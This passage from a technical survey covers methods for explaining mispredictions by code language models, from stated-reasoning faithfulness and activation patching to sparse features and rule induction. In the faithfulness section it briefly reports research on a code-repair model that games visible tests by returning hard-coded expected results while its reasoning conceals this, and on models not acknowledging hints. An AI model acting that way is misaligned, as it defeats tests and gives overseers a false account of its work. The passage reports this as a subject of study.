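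Some of these wrong citations are only slips in numbering. For one five-line program, a model correctly identified a modulo by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. In other cases, models confused the rules themselves, such as by citing the rule about `break` for a misplaced `continue`. Marinov and colleagues also swapped the meanings of familiar operators, such as plus and minus, and gave the models the new rules. Median accuracy on the human-written programs fell by 19 points, which suggests that the models partly relied on the usual meanings, though unfamiliar rules may also just be harder to apply.

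The newest models in a study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska gave much better reasons. Experts who didn't know which model had written a response checked the reasoning behind every correct prediction of a program's output on LiveCodeBench. They judged it flawed 55.1 percent of the time for Llama 3.2, 10.3 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder, and 0.2 percent for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The LiveCodeBench programs contain everything needed to work out the answer, whereas Hu and colleagues' functions call code that the models didn't receive. This difference could explain why recent models do so well on one task and so badly on the other.

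Sound reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable answer. Renaming variables lowered Gemini 3's accuracy from 100 to 68.1 percent, while GPT-5.2's rose slightly to 98.5 percent.

### Whether the reasoning influences the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set out three requirements for faithful reasoning, where P is the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer:

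- Sufficiency: the reasoning leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once we know the reasoning, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

A model's reasoning can look relevant to its code but leave out what determined that code. In one failure that Jia and colleagues study, a model is trained to repair code and rewarded for passing tests it can see. It returns a table of the expected results, but its reasoning describes a search for the bug and never mentions the test answers. In a separate experiment on science questions, the team looked at cases where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent.

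In *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of a model's reasoning affects the accuracy of its data analysis code. They had six model configurations answer 304 questions in both SQL, a database language, and Python. In some runs, the model wrote coherent reasoning before its code. In others, the prompt contained unrelated filler, scrambled steps or the reasoning for a different question. Average accuracy with these substitutes was within half a percentage point of accuracy with coherent reasoning, and none of the differences was statistically detectable.

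Coherent reasoning had no detectable advantage over writing the code directly, so the substitutes had little benefit to remove, and the result doesn't establish that the models ignore their reasoning. Leelar and colleagues also point out that they didn't edit the models' own reasoning. A more direct test would be to save the reasoning from one failed run, change a single claim in it and let the model write the code again. In the off-by-one example, the engineer could change "stop before n" to "include n" and keep the request the same. If Δ hardly changes, that claim had little influence on the bracket.

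### Using stated reasons as hypotheses

A stated reason is still useful because it suggests what to test, and it takes almost no effort to get. It can also name a cause that token scores can't express, such as a false assumption about a called function. In the use-after-free example, the model's explanation suggests that the outdated comment led to the verdict. Two edits could test this:

| Edit | If the comment led to the verdict | If the real bug did |
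|---|---|---|
| Correct the comment, keep the bug | Changes to "safe" | Stays "vulnerable" |
| Repair the bug, keep the comment | Stays "vulnerable" | Changes to "safe" |

If the verdict stays "vulnerable" after each edit, the comment and the bug may each be enough alone, or the model may be relying on something else, such as the calls to `free`. Making both edits at once would help distinguish these explanations. Attribution graphs are meant to trace how the comment affected the computation inside the network, which these tests can't show.

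The off-by-one error has at least two plausible explanations. The model may treat `range(1, n)` as if it included n, or it may have missed the words "including n" in the request. If its stated reason is that the loop "covers 1 to n", that suggests the first explanation, which the engineer can test by asking for the same function with a `while` loop. If the problem is `range`, the model should usually write `while i <= n` and get the right sum. If it missed the words, it should write `while i < n` and repeat the error.

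## Tracing the error inside the network

Editing a program can show that a token changed a prediction, but a model may use the same token in different ways. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that identifies the programming language of a snippet. An attribution method gives `<` a high score, but the model may have treated it as a comparison or as the start of `<?`, which opens a block of PHP. The score doesn't show which, so the engineer has to examine the computation between the input and the answer.

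### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A transformer with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has around 30 layers. For every token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to those numbers. The attention heads in a layer bring in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward neurons compute new values from the token's own list. All the numbers the model computes for a particular input are called activations, while the weights stay the same for every input.

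After the last layer, a language model compares the final list h with a stored list w for each token in its vocabulary, and the result is that token's logit. The contrast score, the wrong answer's logit minus the correct one's, is therefore

Δ = (w_wrong − w_correct) · h / s

where s is a scaling factor. Since h is the sum of everything the layers added, the engineer can split Δ into contributions from single neurons. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, do this for outdated function calls. For example, a library has removed the `loop` argument from its function `wait_for`, but a model that learned from older code still passes it. Where the call should end, the model prefers a comma to the closing parenthesis. A neuron that adds the vector v, multiplied by its activation k, contributes k × (w_wrong − w_correct) · v / s to the comma's lead.

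This sum covers only direct contributions. A neuron in layer 3 may add almost nothing directly to Δ but change what layers 4 to 30 compute.

### Clusters and probes

Sharma and colleagues use latent concept analysis, which groups activations by similarity. They ran 30,000 snippets through three code models and sorted the tokens' activations in each layer into 350 clusters. One cluster contained comparison operators such as `<`, `==` and `!=`, and another contained `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`. To explain a prediction, they use integrated gradients to pick the most influential tokens and a simple classifier to assign each token's activations to a cluster. If the classifier assigns `<` to a cluster of PHP tags, the model probably represented it as a PHP tag.

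Three researchers judged these explanations for the language-identification task. The top token alone explained the prediction in 24.3 percent of cases, and the cluster helped in another 37.0 percent. The judges had also read a language model's assessment of whether the cluster helped, which may have influenced them. Sharma and colleagues left out tokens that appear more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and `;`. The attribution scores were also unstable when the task was to detect compile errors.

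A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether code is safe, from a model's activations. Majdinasab and colleagues advise keeping the probe much smaller than the model, since a powerful probe might compute the property by itself.

Even a small, accurate probe may find information that the model doesn't use. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python programs that the model had written. For each of five vulnerability types, a probe on the best layer distinguished safe programs from vulnerable ones with 71 to 87 percent accuracy. Yan and Yao then switched off the 256 attention heads with the most accurate probes, one at a time, and measured how far the model's preference for the safe program shifted. A head's probe rank was almost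 uncorrelated with its effect, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head never ranked higher than 64th in probe accuracy.

The model has 1,024 heads, so the correlation over all of them could be stronger. Still, the result is a good reason to do more than train a probe. If a probe can decode "overflow" from a detector's activations, the activations contain that information, but the detector may not have used it.

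### Activation patching

To find out which activations mattered, the engineer can change them. Activation patching works like this:

1. Run the model on the misjudged program and on a similar program that it judges correctly, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the misjudged program again, but replace the activations at one position in one layer with those from the correct run.
3. Let the later layers continue from there, and record the new Δ.
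4. Repeat this for other positions and layers.

The share of the difference that the copy restores is

R = (Δ_misjudged − Δ_patched) / (Δ_misjudged − Δ_correct)

R is 0 if the copy changes nothing and 1 if it brings Δ to its value in the correct run. R is unreliable when the two original scores are close, because the denominator is then tiny.

The two programs also have to line up. In the running example, the graph network misses an overflow when `a = 43;` follows the write. The version without that line is a poor partner because it has no nodes to copy from for the extra statement. The version with `a = 80;` has the same graph apart from the number. Suppose the network follows rule 1, which compares the index's last value with the array size, so that it flags the version with 80. Suppose also that each statement is a single node, and that Δ is 1.2 with 43 and −1.8 with 80. These invented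 results come from copying one node at a time after the last of the network's five rounds of exchange:

| Node copied from the version with 80 | Δ after copying | R |
|---|---|---|
| `arr[a] = 'X';` | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| The added assignment | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `char arr[55];` | 1.2 | 0 |

For the write, R is (1.2 + 1.2) / (1.2 + 1.8), or 0.8. Most of the difference is in the write's own node, so the later assignment must have changed the numbers there. If the added assignment had scored 0.8 and the write 0.1, the write's node would have been nearly the same in both runs, and the new node would have outweighed it.

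These two faults may need different repairs. If the new node outweighs the write, it might be enough to base the prediction on the highest-scoring node alone instead of combining all the nodes. If the write's own numbers are wrong, that probably wouldn't help, and retraining is the better option.

The result depends on which two versions are compared. Both versions here contain a second assignment to the index, so patching between them can't detect any effect of simply having that assignment. The engineer can also copy in the other direction, from the misjudged run to the correct one, to check whether the same node is enough to cause the error.

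Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues applied patching to real code models in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). They wrote 45 short Python functions and changed one or two details in each so that the name or comment contradicted the code, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then predicted what the functions return. Accuracy fell by an average of 40 percentage points, and many of the wrong answers matched the misleading word. They kept only pairs of original and changed functions that misled at least one of the models, so the drop is weak evidence about ordinary code.

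In one case, where the word "odd" contradicted the code, copying had a strong effect at three places: at "odd" in the early layers, at the `0` in the parity check somewhat later, and at the last token near the end. The medians over all output-prediction runs follow the same pattern:

| Position | Layer with the highest R | Highest R |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
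| The last token | 23–26 | 1.00 |

The values near 1 are expected. In the earliest layers, the two runs differ almost only at the changed token, so copying it amounts to undoing the edit. In the final layers, the answer depends only on the last token. The middle row is the main finding. Half of the runs had at most one such token, which suggests that the conflict passes through very few places. For the "odd" function, the misleading word seems to have changed how the model represented the `0` in the code itself. The 0.52 is somewhat inflated because a token in between counted only if its R was at least 0.3.

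A search for the components responsible for an error can succeed or fail depending on how many it keeps. Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, looked for the parts of code models that make them prefer Python to other languages. They ranked attention heads and feed-forward blocks by their effect, kept the top ones, and compared the extracted group with 30 random groups of the same size. The extracted group beat the random ones in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language when they kept 12 components, and in 6 when they kept 40. An engineer who reports that an error comes from a few components should therefore say how many the search could keep and how the group it found compared with random groups of the same size.

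Patching can also help distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that the model failed to use. Early results in *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) suggest that when models import a library such as OpenCV under the wrong name, the cause is the surrounding context rather than a gap in the training data. If so, adding more training examples of the library might not help much.

### Steering a model back to the right type

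Patching needs a matching program for every error. Activation steering instead averages the difference in activations between paired programs over many pairs, then adds the resulting vector to the activations for new programs. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) uses steering to study why the StarCoderBase models predict wrong types in Python and TypeScript.

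The researchers started with real files in which the model correctly predicted a type. They then renamed variables and types or removed other type annotations until the model got it wrong. In a 70-line Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`, a type the model made up. The obvious explanation is that the model guesses the type from the variable's name.

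For each layer, the steering vector is the average difference at the last token before the prediction:

v = average of [activations(original) − activations(edited)]

Lucchetti and Guha added the vectors at five neighbouring layers and tested them on programs that they hadn't used to build the vectors. The model had mispredicted every one of these programs, so any correct answer is a correction. The table gives the percentage corrected in Python, with random vectors for comparison:

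| Edits that caused the error | 1B model | Random vector | 7B model | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Removed annotations | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| Any of these | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

Vectors from TypeScript corrected 85 percent of the 1B model's errors on Python programs with renamed types, almost as many as the Python vectors did. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a sound, language-independent way of predicting types, and that the edits stop them from recognising that the task is type prediction.

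This is plausible for renamed types. The model must still have been able to produce the correct type, because one fixed vector can't contain the right type for hundreds of different programs. But the vector might also work by steering the model away from arbitrary names like `Type0`, which the edits introduced in both languages. The evidence is weak for renamed variables, because steering the 1B model corrected only 7 percentage points more errors than a random vector did. In cases like `config`, the model may really have relied on the name.

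*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mix of sound and faulty computation when models produced unbalanced parentheses. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, some attention heads and neurons reliably promoted the correct number of closing parentheses, while others promoted the wrong number. Errors occurred when the unreliable components had the larger combined effect. A steering method raised some models' accuracy on this task from 0 to around 100 percent.

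Where the engineer adds the vector also matters. In Yan and Yao's experiments, Llama wrote code vulnerable to cross-site scripting in 54.9 percent of test tasks. Steering at the heads with the largest measured effect lowered this to 17.6 percent, while steering at the heads with the best probes lowered it only to 52.9 percent. The more effective steering also reduced the share of programs that worked from 90.2 to 78.4 percent. Yan and Yao chose the settings using the same test tasks, so the figures are probably a little optimistic.

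### Sparse features

Patching and steering locate an influence without saying what it represents. Looking at single neurons rarely helps, because the same neuron may respond to Python syntax, academic citations and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures. It is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features a, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from them:

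a = f(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec

The function f sets small values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero features)

so that a few features at a time have to account for each list. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature, or at the tokens that it makes more likely, and try to name it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched for features linked to incorrect code. They had Gemma-2-2b, a small model, write solutions to the short Python tasks in MBPP and compared the features active just before each solution began. The feature that best predicted incorrect programs had an F1 score of 0.821.

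That score overstates how well the feature detected wrong programs. The feature had a recall of 98.5 percent and a precision of 70.3 percent, so it flagged most programs. If 70 percent of the programs were wrong, flagging every one would also give an F1 of 0.82. A better measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong program scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. It was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The feature was also hard to name, since it promoted variants of `None` along with words from several foreign languages.

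Tahimic and Cheng steered the model with a different feature, one that was active mostly before correct programs. In one case, steering corrected a function that had returned zero for every character in a string, so that it counted the characters properly. Overall, steering corrected 4.04 percent of the wrong programs but broke 14.66 percent of the correct ones. Removing the feature broke 83.6 percent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 percent for an unrelated feature. But without the feature, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, so the feature may have more to do with writing code than with writing it correctly.

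### Attribution graphs and CodeCircuit

An attribution graph connects features across layers to show how the input led to a particular output. Building one starts with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce what a feed-forward block computes instead of the activations it receives. The software replaces the real blocks with transcoders to get a model whose parts can be named. It also adds an error node for whatever each transcoder fails to reproduce.

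The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The weight of an edge from node i to node j is

w = (activation of i) × (effect of one unit of i on j)

The software then removes nodes with little influence on the output. To trace a misprediction, the engineer would measure each node's influence on Δ and read the remaining paths backwards from the wrong answer.

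The method leaves error nodes and attention patterns unexplained. Error nodes have no interpretable meaning, so a graph explains little when they carry much of the influence. The method holds attention fixed at its values from the original run. In the use-after-free example, where an outdated comment misled a language model, the graph could show how the model used the comment's content but not why it attended to the comment.

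He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, used attribution graphs to predict whether code is correct without running it. Gemma-2-2B-it wrote solutions to MBPP tasks in Python, Java and C++, and GPT-4o labelled each line as right or wrong. He and colleagues built a graph for every line and summarised it in numbers, such as how many features were active, how densely they were connected, and how much influence came from error nodes. A set of decision trees then predicted the label from these numbers. In the table, AUROC is in percent, and the baselines are measures such as the model's confidence in its tokens:

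| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines labelled wrong | 18% | 38% | 33% |
| AUROC, best baseline | 51.4 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| AUROC, CodeCircuit | 79.9 | 68.1 | 72.2 |
| AUROC, trained on another language | 53–55 | 59–62 | 57–59 |
| Correct lines flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones | 78% | 80% | 81% |

CodeCircuit clearly beats the baselines, but most of its advantage disappears when the training and test languages differ. An engineer who used it to catch nearly every wrong line would also have to check about four-fifths of the correct ones.

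The labels are another reason for doubt. Once a line violated the task's requirements, GPT-4o had to mark every later line as wrong. Wrong lines therefore tend to come late in a program, and the graphs of late lines probably look different because more code precedes them. Line position could then account for some of the AUROC, which would fit its rise from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. A baseline that uses only the line number would test this, but none of the baselines does.

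One case in the study comes closer to explaining an error. The model wrote a binary search with `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, a mistake that can make the loop run forever. He et al. traced the mistake to a feature in the middle layers, and when they set this feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. The feature evidently contributed to the mistake, but describing it as a habit of greedy matching is only their interpretation, and they don't report whether zeroing some other feature would also have worked.

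### When internal tracing is worth the work

All these methods need the model's activations, which commercial services don't provide. Attribution graphs also need transcoders for the particular model and a lot of computation per prediction. He et al. skipped inputs of more than 550 characters, a limit that would exclude many ordinary functions.

For most errors, it makes sense to start by editing the program, which requires only the model's answers. Internal tracing is worthwhile when the same error recurs in many programs, the remaining explanations require different repairs, and the engineer can change the model. Patching is a good first tracing method if matched programs are available, because it measures an effect directly and requires no extra training.

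The best neurons to edit when repairing an error may differ from those that caused it. Gu and colleagues compared the neurons that an attribution method identified as responsible for outdated function calls with those best suited to correcting them. Only about a quarter to a third of the neurons in one set were also in the other. Their repair method, which selects neurons by how easily they can shift Δ, raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 20.1 to 66.7 percent. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the edited neurons caused the error.

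If the faulty model is commercial, the engineer might trace an open model that makes the same mistake. The trace can suggest what to test, but the two models may arrive at the mistake differently. Kumar and colleagues linked the preference for Python to components in layer 9 of CodeLlama-7B but in layer 29 of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model of similar size.

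## Finding what many mispredictions have in common

The methods so far explain one misprediction at a time. Suppose an engineer has traced a missed overflow to `a = 43;`, the assignment after the write, and suspects that the network compares the index's last value with the array size. If the network learned this rule, it should also apply it to programs the engineer hasn't traced. To check, the engineer turns the suspected rule into a condition on the input and counts how often the network is wrong when the condition holds.

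These counts are invented, for 1,000 test programs of which the network gets 50 wrong:

| Condition | Programs | Errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 100% |
| More than one assignment to the index | 200 | 42 | 21% | 84% |
| An assignment to the index after the write | 60 | 40 | 67% | 80% |
| A later assignment that makes an illegal index legal, or the reverse | 42 | 40 | 95% | 80% |

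Each of the last three conditions is a misprediction rule, a readable condition on inputs under which a model is wrong more often than usual. A rule's precision is the share of the programs it covers that the model gets wrong, and its recall is the share of all the model's errors that it covers.

The last row is the best evidence for the engineer's suspicion. The network made no errors on the other 18 programs with a later assignment. If it had treated any second assignment as a fix, it would have missed every overflow among them. The two middle rows are also true, but an engineer who stopped there might have blamed the number of assignments.

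### Searching for misprediction rules

This engineer already had a suspicion. *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* describes a search that doesn't need one, and applies it to models that Facebook used in software engineering. The method, machine learning model diagnosis (MMD), needs a trained model and a table with a row for each case, a column for each feature and the correct answers. Buchwinkler, in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, a master's thesis that builds on MMD, explains how it works:

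1. Run the model on every case and mark each prediction right or wrong.
2. Form simple conditions from the features. A number gives conditions such as `files_removed > 2`, with thresholds that divide the cases into groups of equal size. A category gives conditions such as "the language is C" and "the language is not C".
3. Join conditions with "and" to make a rule. MMD keeps a short list of the best rules so far, adds one condition to a rule on the list, and compares the result with the worst rule there.
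4. If the best rule covers too few errors, set aside the cases it covers and search the rest for another. The final explanation joins these rules with "or".

MMD scores a rule by a weighted sum of its precision, recall and length, with the most weight on precision. All three are necessary because a rule that covers only one error has perfect precision, a rule that covers every case has perfect recall, and a long enough rule can list the errors one by one.

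Eberlein, Cito and Grunske's *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* recounts two of the Facebook cases. In the first, MMD examined Bug2Commit, a tool that looks for the code change behind a bug, and found that long iOS crash traces, the records of what an app was doing when it crashed, accounted for many of its errors. Engineers then gave the model additional features, and it made fewer mistakes. The other model, Oncall Recommendation, relied on a legacy feature that added noise to its rankings. The rules helped engineers identify and suppress the conditions under which this happened.

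The drop in Bug2Commit's errors is better evidence than the rule alone because it followed a change the engineers made. But it doesn't establish that trace length was the problem. Long traces may contain more irrelevant calls or come from unusual kinds of crash, and the new features could have helped in either case.

### Faster searches

MMD forms conditions from every feature, so it slows down quickly as the number of features grows. Gesi and Shen (2023) observe in *Leveraging Feature Bias for Scalable Misprediction Explanation of Machine Learning Models* that the values of a feature are often very unevenly distributed, and that models tend to do badly on cases with rare values. Their tool, BGMD, uses this to guide the search and cuts diagnosis time by 92 percent. A companion method, MAPS, gives the error-prone cases with rare values more weight in retraining. It improved predictions on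 those cases without lowering overall performance.

MMDFast, which Eberlein and colleagues presented in 2025, narrows the search differently. It trains a second model, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), to predict whether the original model will be wrong. It then ranks the features by how well the forest's splits on them separate wrong predictions from right ones, and keeps the top three. A small decision tree on those three features supplies candidate rules of at most two conditions each, and MMDFast picks the one with the highest value of

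F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The default β of 0.5 favours precision. The tool repeats this on the remaining cases until its rules cover 60 percent of the errors.

Across 11 datasets, MMDFast was 51 to 1,638 times faster than MMD, and its rules had a significantly higher F1 score on ten of them. When Eberlein and colleagues kept only the top three features but still used MMD's own rule search, MMD ran at most 9.8 times faster and its rules were about as good as before. The better rules therefore seem to come mainly from the decision trees. No direct comparison with BGMD is available because Gesi and Shen's published files don't include the tool.

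### Errors in predicting merge conflicts

One of the datasets describes about 50,000 commits from Python projects by 28 features, such as the number of lines added. The task is to predict merge conflicts, which arise when version-control software can't combine two sets of changes automatically. Good models are right about 95 percent of the time. MMD described the remaining errors with this rule:

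`parallel_changed_file_num > 0 and files_removed > 2`

MMDFast produced this one:

`(parallel_changed_file_num > 0 and commit_num > 1) or line_added > 23`

The last two rows of the table convert the published figures into counts for 10,000 commits with 500 errors.

| | MMD | MMDFast |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 37 minutes | Under 2 seconds |
| Precision | 0.186 | 0.344 |
| Recall | 0.443 | 0.617 |
| Commits flagged | About 1,190 | About 900 |
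| Errors among them | About 220 | About 310 |

If 5 percent of predictions are wrong, flagging commits at random would give a precision of 0.05. MMD's rule achieves 3.7 times that precision, and MMDFast's achieves 6.9 times. This is good enough for a warning that a prediction needs a second look, but the model is still right on roughly two-thirds of the commits that MMDFast flags. The 5 percent is approximate because it comes from sophisticated models, whereas the experiment used a random forest with default settings. MMDFast's recall of 0.617 mostly reflects its target of 60 percent.

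The rules may be less informative about the model than they appear from these numbers. Judging by its name, `parallel_changed_file_num` counts the files that both sides changed. If there are none, a conflict is hardly possible, and almost any model will get the case right. The condition `> 0` may therefore do little more than exclude the easy cases. A fairer baseline would be the error rate among commits with at least one such file. If that rate were 30 percent, a precision of 0.344 would be barely better than picking from those commits at random.

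A slightly different sample could also have produced a rule with different features. The top feature had an importance of 0.182, and the next five all scored between 0.060 and 0.070. Lines added ranked third, barely ahead of duration and lines removed. On PHP projects duration ranked third, and on Java and Ruby projects lines removed did. The Python rule is therefore not evidence that added lines cause more trouble than removed ones.

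### Features for source code

The merge-conflict model takes commit statistics as input, not code, so the rules can use the same features. A vulnerability detector takes tokens or a graph, so the engineer has to choose which properties of the code to put in the table. The table can include any property that software can measure, even if the model didn't receive it in that form.

| Feature of the function | What a high error rate could indicate |
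|---|---|
| Longer than the model's token limit | The relevant line never reached the model |
| Label from a commit that changed many functions | Wrong labels |
| From a project absent from the training data | A rule that works only on familiar projects |
| Calls `memcpy` after a correct length check | A shortcut based on the call |
| Decisive check is in another function | Missing context |
| Assigns to the index after the write | Rule 1 or rule 2 from the running example |

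The last feature comes from tracing a single error. This is probably the best way to find features, because a search can only combine the columns it has. Without a column for later assignments, MMD might identify program length instead, since every added assignment makes a program longer. Complexity measures, such as the number of loops or independent paths through the code, are easy to add because existing tools compute them.

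It also helps to look for patterns in false positives and false negatives separately. A detector that treats `memcpy` as a sign of danger will raise more false alarms on functions that contain it and miss fewer bugs there. If the table marks both kinds of error as "wrong", the two effects can cancel out. For generated code, the columns can describe the request, such as which library it names or whether it includes a worked example. Running the tests can show which programs are wrong.

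### Patterns of tokens

An engineer with no good guesses can give each distinct token its own column. This can create thousands of columns, and many search methods then return hundreds of overlapping rules. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer et al., 2021) introduced PREMISE, a method for finding a small set of patterns that together describe where a classifier errs. A pattern can require several tokens at once and allow alternatives, such as "what" with "color", "colors" or "colour". In C, a similar pattern might be `sizeof` with either `memcpy` or `memmove`.

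PREMISE uses the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the patterns that allow the shortest description of the data. Suppose a detector misjudges 100 of 1,000 functions, and `memcpy` occurs in 50 of the 1,000. Specifying which 50 takes log₂ C(1000, 50), or about 282 bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 40 of the 50 are misjudged functions, someone who already knows which predictions were wrong needs less information, because we can describe the two groups separately:

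log₂ C(100, 40) + log₂ C(900, 10) ≈ 170 bits

This saves 112 bits, so `memcpy` is worth including. If only 5 of the 50 were misjudged, the same proportion as in the whole dataset, the separate descriptions would take about 280 bits. That saves 2 bits, but just naming one token from a vocabulary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so PREMISE would leave `memcpy` out.

Hedderich and colleagues tested PREMISE on language tasks rather than code. One model, which finds names of people, places and organisations, had an F1 score of 0.93 on text like its training data but only 0.61 on a second dataset. PREMISE described its errors on the second dataset with 190 patterns. Some involved brackets, which are written differently in that dataset. Others contained words such as "God" and "Jesus" and came from Bible excerpts that had no labels at all, so the fault was in the dataset. Further training on five matching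 sentences for each of the top 50 patterns raised the F1 score to 0.67, while training on randomly chosen sentences raised it only to 0.62.

*Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (2023) compares PREMISE with more than ten other methods on artificial data with known patterns. Only PREMISE gave a description without redundant patterns when the data were noisy and one kind of label was much rarer than the other. This matters for good models, whose errors are much rarer than their correct predictions.

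PREMISE records which tokens are present but not their order. This is a problem for code, and these tests don't cover it. In the running example, the safe program and the unsafe one contain the same tokens. Adding items that describe order or data flow, such as "assignment to the index after the write", solves this. Hedderich and colleagues did something similar for a model that answers questions about pictures. After they added the correct answer as an extra item, the questions about when someone took a picture split into two groups. The model was mostly right when the answer was "daytime" or "nighttime" and more often wrong when it was "morning" or "evening".

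### Comparing complexity

A simpler approach is to pick one property and compare its distribution among hits and misses. Suneja and colleagues did this in 2021 with measures of code complexity. Their hits and misses were all vulnerable functions that the graph network had correctly flagged. A function was a hit if the bug was still present after the function was shrunk to a minimal program, and a miss if the bug was gone. Signal-aware recall uses the same distinction. The team kept only functions that stayed in one group across several versions of the network.

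On s-bAbI, 88 percent of the misses had a loop, compared with 23 percent of the hits. The misses also had higher Halstead difficulty, a measure that rises with the variety of operators in a program and the reuse of its variables and constants. On Juliet, the network did somewhat better on functions with fewer than 5 independent paths and consistently failed on those with more than 10, but the hits and misses overlapped more than on s-bAbI.

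The failure rate for functions with loops depends on the number of hits and misses as well as on these percentages. With 900 hits and 100 misses, 207 hits and 88 misses would contain a loop, so the network would fail on 30 percent of the functions with a loop and 2 percent of those without. With 500 hits and 500 misses, it would fail on 79 percent of the functions with a loop.

Loops may be hard for the network, but the measurement could also produce this difference. A loop makes a function longer, and a longer function gives the shrinking procedure more chances to delete the bug before it deletes something else. Comparing functions of equal length with and without loops would help tell the two explanations apart.

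### Rules that fit by chance

A search that tries enough rules will find some that fit the errors by luck. Hedderich and colleagues warn that methods that judge rules one at a time can discover millions in pure noise. With 28 features, ten thresholds for each and two directions, there are 560 simple conditions and 156,520 pairs of them. If none of the pairs were related to the errors, a significance test at the 1 percent level would let through up to about 1,565 of them. PREMISE uses a 1 percent test with no correction for the number of patterns tried, and relies on description length to reject most of the false patterns.

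The best protection is to test the rules on errors that played no part in the search:

1. Use only functions that the model didn't train on, since it may have memorised the answers to the others.
2. Set some of them aside before looking at any errors. Setting aside whole projects is best, because it keeps most near-copies of a function from ending up on both sides.
3. Search the rest, and write down the few rules to test.
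4. Measure their precision on the functions set aside, and compare it with the error rate there.

In *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022) built such a check into their search for errors in two question-answering models. They learned rules from 90 percent of their development data and dropped any rule that was less than 60 percent accurate on the other 10 percent. The 404 rules for the first model covered only 14.1 percent of its errors, while the 81 for the second covered 60.8 percent.

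A held-out check can also fail if errors are scarce. Suppose the error rate is 5 percent, and a rule covers ten held-out functions, three of which the model gets wrong. A useless rule covering ten functions would include three or more errors only 1.2 percent of the time. But if the engineer tests 20 independent useless rules of this size, the chance that at least one does so is about 21 percent. With 50 errors in total, a 90/10 split would leave about five for the check, so it makes sense to hold out a larger share and test only one or two rules.

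### From a pattern to a cause

A rule that passes this check predicts errors, but it may not identify their cause. Functions with `memcpy` might come mostly from one project with poor labels, and the detector's apparent errors would then be due to the labels, not `memcpy`. Similarly, Palacio and colleagues found that the apparent effect of buggy code, described earlier, disappeared after they controlled for length. Gao and colleagues point out that people who read only the errors can also mistake a feature for the cause of failure when it is just as common in successes.

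The next step is therefore to read a sample of the errors that the rule covers and check their labels. Several of Gao and colleagues' rules for questions about location covered sensible answers that the scoring had counted as wrong. If the labels are right, the engineer can test the suspected feature by adding it to programs and removing it, with control edits for comparison.

### Retraining on simplified programs

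If many errors suggest that a detector relies on irrelevant code, the engineer can also change its training data. Suneja and colleagues used delta debugging to make simpler training programs. They shrank each training function as in P2IM, kept every valid intermediate version, and labelled each version by whether it still had the bug. This produced 9 times as many programs as the original training set for s-bAbI, 9.6 times for Juliet, and 53 times for D2A, whose functions come from real projects and are much longer.

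The table shows how retraining changed the graph network's ratio of signal-aware recall to ordinary recall. The first starting value is calculated from the reported 113 percent improvement.

| Dataset | Simplified programs added | Signal-aware recall ÷ recall | Ordinary recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | Half the size of the training set | About 45% → 96% | Stayed high |
| Juliet | All | 12.8% → 61.9% | Stayed near 100% |
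| D2A | Several amounts | Up 13.3 percent | Up 22.1 percent |

More data alone doesn't explain the gains on the two artificial datasets. Adding ordinary programs instead of simplified ones made little difference on s-bAbI and none on Juliet. D2A had no spare functions for this comparison, but the rise in ordinary recall suggests that the network had been trained on too little data.

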